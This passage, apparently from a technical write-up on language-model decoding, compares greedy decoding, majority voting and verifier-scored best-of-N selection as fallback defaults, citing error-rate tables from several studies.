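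Older studies compare against greedy decoding but do not use it as a fallback. *Reranking Overgenerated Responses for End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022) sampled 20 responses at each point in a dialogue and found that some were much closer to the reference response than the greedy response was, while others were much further from the reference. For mathematics problems, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) reports the share of wrong final answers under three ways of choosing an answer, one of which is a vote that weights each sample by its reward model score.

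| Model | Greedy | Majority vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown a few examples | 54.3% | 41.4% | 27.8% |
| Trained on worked solutions | 41.1% | 22.3% | 14.1% |
| Also trained with a reward model | 31.2% | 17.8% | 12.7% |

For the second model, always falling back on greedy decoding would lower accuracy by 27 points, and returning the greedy output half the time would lower it by 13.5. With a reward model this good, a cautious fallback rule does more harm than the errors it is meant to prevent.

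### Which default to use when greedy output is poor

The derivations do not depend on how the default output was produced, so any other output can serve as the default. This matters for models whose greedy output is worse than a random sample, such as some small reasoning models.

Some greedy failures are easy to detect, such as the loops that Jiang and colleagues found. A program can check the greedy output for repeated text and, if it finds any, use a random sample as the fallback instead. One of the methods in their study stops greedy decoding at the first repetition, which also saves computation.

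If the answers have a short final result, a majority vote is often a stronger default than the greedy output, and it can reuse the samples best-of-N has already drawn. Its error rate was 13 to 19 points lower than that of greedy decoding for all seven models in the 2022 mathematics study. Liang and Kawaguchi found that with 48 samples, a majority vote was right on 82.4% of problems from MATH, slightly more than the verifier's 81.0%.

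A scorer also has to be more accurate to improve on a stronger default. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) drew 32 samples from a small model for each of 512 GSM8K questions and deliberately reversed some of an accurate verifier's verdicts.

| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One random sample | 20.9% |
| Majority vote | 45.5% |
| Best-of-32, 10% of verdicts reversed | 53.1% |
| Best-of-32, 30% of verdicts reversed | 28.7% |

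The verifier with 30% of its verdicts reversed beats a random sample but loses to the vote by 17 points.

Voting fails when the model's most common answer is wrong, and more samples can't fix this. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) describes this as a ceiling on any vote. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the vote chose a wrong plan on 18 to 34 of the 183 tasks, depending on the set of plans, even though a right one was among the candidates. On one task, the same wrong plan received 25 of 32 votes. A rule that keeps the default whenever it has strong support would also keep that wrong plan.

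The best default may therefore differ between models and tasks. A developer can compare greedy decoding, a random sample and a majority vote on one set of labelled prompts, then use a second set to choose the margin for whichever default did best. Using the same prompts for both steps would invalidate the guarantee, because the chosen default would look better on those prompts than it is.
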